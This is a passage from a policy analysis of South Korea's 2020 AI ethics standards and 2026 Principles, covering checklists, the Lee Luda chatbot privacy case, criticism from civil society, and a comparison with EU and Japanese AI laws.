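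Korea has moved away from the OECD and EU texts in its treatment of users. The EU group's assessment list and most of the OECD's duties are for those who build or run AI systems, while Korea's 2026 guidance gives ordinary users nearly as many roles as suppliers. Under the guidance, an office worker who writes a report with a chatbot should check the output, tell readers about the use of AI where the context calls for it, and not shift responsibility onto the AI. According to Money Today, the ministry's reason was that AI has become essential infrastructure and using it is no longer optional.

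In outline, the 2026 Principles look most like Japan's Social Principles. Both have seven principles, starting with human-centredness, under three broader values that include dignity and sustainability. The contents differ more. Japan's council combined fairness, accountability and transparency in a single principle. It also gave education, fair competition and innovation their own principles, which the Korean text does not.

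There is no evidence that the Korean drafters used Japan's text as a model. Dignity was already in the 2020 Standards, and in May 2026 the draft still had six principles and a different third value. The resemblance in numbers appeared only in the second draft, after the public had commented.

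## Did the standards change anything, and what did commentators make of them?

The 2020 Standards led to a national strategy, several checklists and a series of guidebooks, but there is no good evidence that they changed how companies build or use AI. Their first test came within weeks, when a chatbot called Lee Luda fell short of several of the ten key requirements. The privacy regulator then penalised the developer under existing data protection law. Few commentators object to the content of the Korean principles. They mostly complain that a voluntary text can achieve little and that the government puts its AI industry first.

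### The strategy of May 2021

The ministries published a strategy for trustworthy AI on 13 May 2021, in which they admitted that public awareness of AI ethics was low and that people had few practical ways to apply it. The ministries cited a 2020 ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which put Korea 7th of 194 countries for readiness to use AI but 21st of 34 for using it responsibly. They also cited a survey from December 2020 in which only 55 of 456 citizens said they would leave an important personal decision to AI.

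The strategy had three measures for spreading AI ethics. The ministries would write a curriculum and teach it to citizens, students, researchers and developers. They would issue self-assessment checklists for developers and users, all based on the 2020 Standards. They would also open a public forum modelled on the European AI Alliance, an online network through which the European Commission consults more than 4,000 people.

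Much of the rest concerned technology. The ministries planned a guidebook for developers, then tests of whether a product followed it, then a voluntary certificate from industry associations, starting with products such as smart speakers and chatbots. They also planned to spend 65 billion won between 2022 and 2026 on research into AI that can explain its decisions or find and remove its own biases.

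The ten key requirements were less prominent in this technical part. The ministries listed the 2020 Standards among the guidebook's sources, but their worked example started from the OECD's five principles. The ministries broke trustworthiness down into safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. Publicness and solidarity are not on that list, probably because both are hard to turn into software tests.

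### Checklists and guidebooks

The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, was the quickest to issue guidance. Its self-checklist for AI developers and operators, dated 31 May 2021, combines recommendations with duties that companies already had under the Personal Information Protection Act. Because those duties are binding even though the checklist is voluntary, it is the only one of the early checklists with much legal backing.

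MSIT and KISDI followed in 2022 with a draft checklist for the 2020 Standards. MSIT also announced a discussion forum on AI ethics in February of that year. MSIT and the Telecommunications Technology Association published the developers' guidebook, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* ("Guidebook for developing trustworthy AI") (2022), and versions for particular industries followed. The OECD's *Guidelines for development of trustworthy AI*, a catalogue entry on the guidebook, relates it to the May 2021 strategy and to work on trustworthiness by international standards bodies.

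The guidebook is reference material, and it tells developers to pick the parts that suit their working environment and the purpose of their product. A company could therefore leave out whatever it found inconvenient and still say it had used the guidebook.

The industry ministry's standards agency later issued a checklist. Lee (2024), in *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist*, called it the country's first, although MSIT and KISDI already had their draft. Its ten considerations include transparency, privacy and "solidarity-enhancing qualities". Solidarity is rare in foreign lists, so the agency very likely took it from the 2020 Standards, making it one of the clearer signs of the Standards' influence. But the agency also added items such as convenience and autonomy, so companies now had two official lists of ten that did not match. The ministry later cited this sort of confusion as a reason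 for rewriting the standards.

No figures appear to be available on how many companies have used these checklists or guidebooks. Several large companies published AI principles soon after the government did: Naver in February 2021, SK Telecom that May and LG in August 2022. SK Telecom also made a checklist for applying its principles to each product. The trend began before the standards, with Kakao's charter on algorithms in January 2018 and Samsung's principles in 2019, though the standards may have encouraged the later companies. From January 2021, companies also had a more pressing reason to show that they took ethics seriously.

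### The Lee Luda chatbot

ScatterLab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020, the same month the government adopted the standards. Lee Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and ran on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. It produced racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and ScatterLab suspended the service in January 2021.

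The worse problem was the source of the chatbot's sentences. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the regulator found that ScatterLab had used two older apps, Text At and Science of Love, to collect people's conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. It trained its model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users. It then put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database and programmed the chatbot to choose one of them as its reply. A stranger chatting with Lee Luda could therefore receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to a friend or partner.

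| What happened | Key requirements affected | Treatment under data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| ScatterLab reused private messages on the strength of a clause about "new service development" in its apps' terms | Privacy, data management, transparency | Violation: users had not given explicit consent and could not have expected this use |
| It left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data | Privacy, data management | Counted against ScatterLab when the regulator considered whether an exemption for scientific research applied |
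| It posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations | Privacy, data management | Violation of the rule on sharing pseudonymised data |
| It allegedly collected data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent | Privacy | Part of the same case |
| The chatbot made hateful remarks | Diversity, safety | Outside the scope of the law |

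The regulator opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations and ordered ScatterLab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), this consisted of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. The sum was not large for the company, which had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank, according to the May 2021 strategy. But it was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The regulator's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that even experts had disagreed about the case.

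ScatterLab had gathered most of its data and built Lee Luda before the standards existed, so it would be unfair to treat the chatbot as proof that they failed. But the case does show where a voluntary text could have been useful. Data protection law already covered the messages, more precisely than the standards' key requirements on privacy and data management did. Only the standards covered the hateful remarks, and nobody had the job of applying them. Their coverage was also incomplete, because the diversity requirement names race and disability but not sexual orientation, which the 2026 guidance on bias also omits.

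In their account of the scandal, the ministries also mentioned users who made sexual remarks to the chatbot, but none of the ten requirements is about how people treat an AI system.

The Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) concluded in March 2021 that AI ethics had to move from declaring principles to practising them, and suggested that the planned checklist might help. The ministries mentioned Lee Luda several times in their strategy that May, but used a chatbot as their example of a low-risk product. It would need one of five safety checks, while a self-driving car would need all five.

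ScatterLab scrapped the original model, published ethics principles in 2022 and relaunched the chatbot that October with a model that composes its own sentences. These changes were much more likely due to the fine and the public anger than to the 2020 Standards.

### Promotion first, regulation later

The promise in the 2020 preface not to hold back AI research or burden companies unfairly fits a wider pattern in Korean technology policy. Since 2018, Korea's framework law on regulation has included a preference for allowing new technologies first and dealing with harm afterwards. Sponsors of several AI bills copied this preference into their texts. One of these bills also banned some uses of AI and made breaking the ban a crime, which is hard to reconcile with allowing technologies first.

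MSIT took the same position when it presented the new standards at a seminar in January 2021. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds AI Ethics Policy Seminar*, the ministry wanted to ensure that ethical issues "do not hinder the development of AI technology and industry". The Lee Luda scandal was in the news that month.

On this reading, the ten requirements are fairly conventional, and the distinctively Korean part of the document is its aim of helping an industry grow by letting it regulate itself. The requirements are fairly conventional, apart from solidarity, but the aim is less distinctive than this reading suggests. Japan's council and the OECD's governments also promoted AI in their texts, and only the reassurance to companies sets Korea's document apart.

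Promotion and ethics may also conflict less than this reading implies. The ministries argued in 2021 that people would not accept AI unless they trusted it, which gives even a government mainly interested in growth a reason to care about bias and privacy. But this argument only covers harms that the public notices. ScatterLab's models, for example, were on GitHub with the private messages for more than a year before the scandal.

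### Civil society and the Human Rights Commission

In November 2020, before the government adopted its Standards, the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of consumer rights for the age of AI, with eight principles. Seven of these, including fairness, transparency and accountability, overlap with the 2020 Standards. The eighth is relief for people who suffer damage. The government's drafters left this out even though a domestic consumer group had just asked for it, and Korea's official principles did not include it until 2026.

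Most of the other criticism was aimed at AI policy in general. In May 2021, 120 civic groups demanded policies and laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. They evidently did not think voluntary standards were enough, but their demands went far beyond the standards. In July 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, criticised proposed AI laws that aimed to prevent harm but favoured regulating after the event or left out the necessary sanctions. The 2020 preface contains a milder form of the same tension, though the Commission was writing about legislation.

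The complaints had changed little by this year. MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reports that 17 groups criticised a draft national plan in January for stressing the development and use of AI while neglecting its risks, companies' accountability, data protection and redress. They also feared that a larger role for the National Intelligence Service could lead to more surveillance. These objections are serious, but they concern a separate document and are not evidence about the quality of the 2020 Standards.

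### From principles to law

Korea, the EU and Japan have each since passed a law on AI, and these laws differ far more than the principles did. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*.

| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, from prohibited to minimal | One main category, "high-impact AI", plus rules for generative AI and very large systems | None |
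| Banned uses | Eight in the original Act | None | None |
| Reach | Systems used in the EU, wherever the company is | Activities abroad that affect Korea's market or users | Mainly companies in Japan |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won | None; the government can only name offenders |

The EU turned its ethics guidelines into law most directly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after its expert group finished the guidelines. Several of the group's seven requirements reappear in the Act's section on high-risk systems, as articles on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Providers of these systems will have to comply once that section applies.

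Korea's parliament took longer to legislate. Every AI bill introduced before May 2020 lapsed, and a bill that combined several later ones stalled in 2023. Industry thought its duties for high-risk AI were too strict, while civic groups objected to its preference for allowing AI first and regulating it later. The AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage risks, protect users, keep records, provide for human supervision and have a plan for explaining results. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI.

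Loan screening is one of the high-impact uses, so the bank in the earlier example probably has a legal duty to tell applicants about its AI. Under the 2020 Standards, that duty was only moral. The law is now stricter than the ethics text on human supervision, because under the 2026 Principles people need only "make efforts" to allow intervention.

The AI Basic Act's penalties are very light, however. Its highest fine is less than a third of what ScatterLab had to pay under the privacy law in 2021, so a company that misuses personal data in an AI product can still face a larger penalty under the older law.

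Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law requires companies to cooperate with the government, and the government to write guidelines in line with international standards. Kosterit (2026), in *AI Governance in East Asia*, finds that the Korean and Japanese laws both aim to promote AI and make their countries more competitive, but that Korea's tries to balance this with rules for the riskiest uses. That seems fair, and it suggests that "promotion first" now describes Japan better than Korea.

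Both countries kept voluntary principles when they passed laws. Korea's 2026 Principles even have a legal basis in Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, but the government states in the preface that they are not legally binding and do not replace any law. The legal basis places them more clearly above the guidelines of individual ministries, which are supposed to build on them, but it does not give anyone the power to enforce them.

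### Reactions to the 2026 Principles

The main criticism when the government announced the principles on 24 August was that they were not binding. In the Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads a research centre on AI and data policy at Gachon University, said that ethical principles are good to follow but "there are no sanctions for not following them." Choi saw the text as a declaration of what the government considers important. He wanted industries and companies to write concrete codes of conduct for their own services, since the ethical problems vary so much between uses, but he did not ask for penalties.

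An unnamed industry official was more dismissive, telling the newspaper that AI companies obviously had to do these things anyway, so the principles would have little practical effect. This may be true of basic matters such as security, but it is less convincing for a quick redress procedure or for disclosing the copyrighted works in training data, which some companies would rather not do.

According to Money Today, Kakao worried at the August debate that the passage on training data could influence parliament's later decisions. If voluntary principles can shape future laws, they matter even without sanctions, and companies have reason to argue over the wording.

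Officials and politicians have not made clear whether that is the intention. At the same debate, Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI division, described the principles as standards that everyone should be able to agree on "before enacting laws", though the AI Basic Act had already been in force for almost seven months. Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament, promised to back the principles with legislation. But a different ministry official presented good compliance as a way to avoid more regulation.

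The government has responded to the charge of vagueness by saying that more detail will follow. According to Money Today, MSIT plans a guide with worked cases, self-checklists for different sectors and teaching materials for different groups. None of these came with the final text, and it is unclear whether any had appeared by early December. After the 2020 Standards, companies waited until 2022 for the promised checklist, which was still a draft when they received it.
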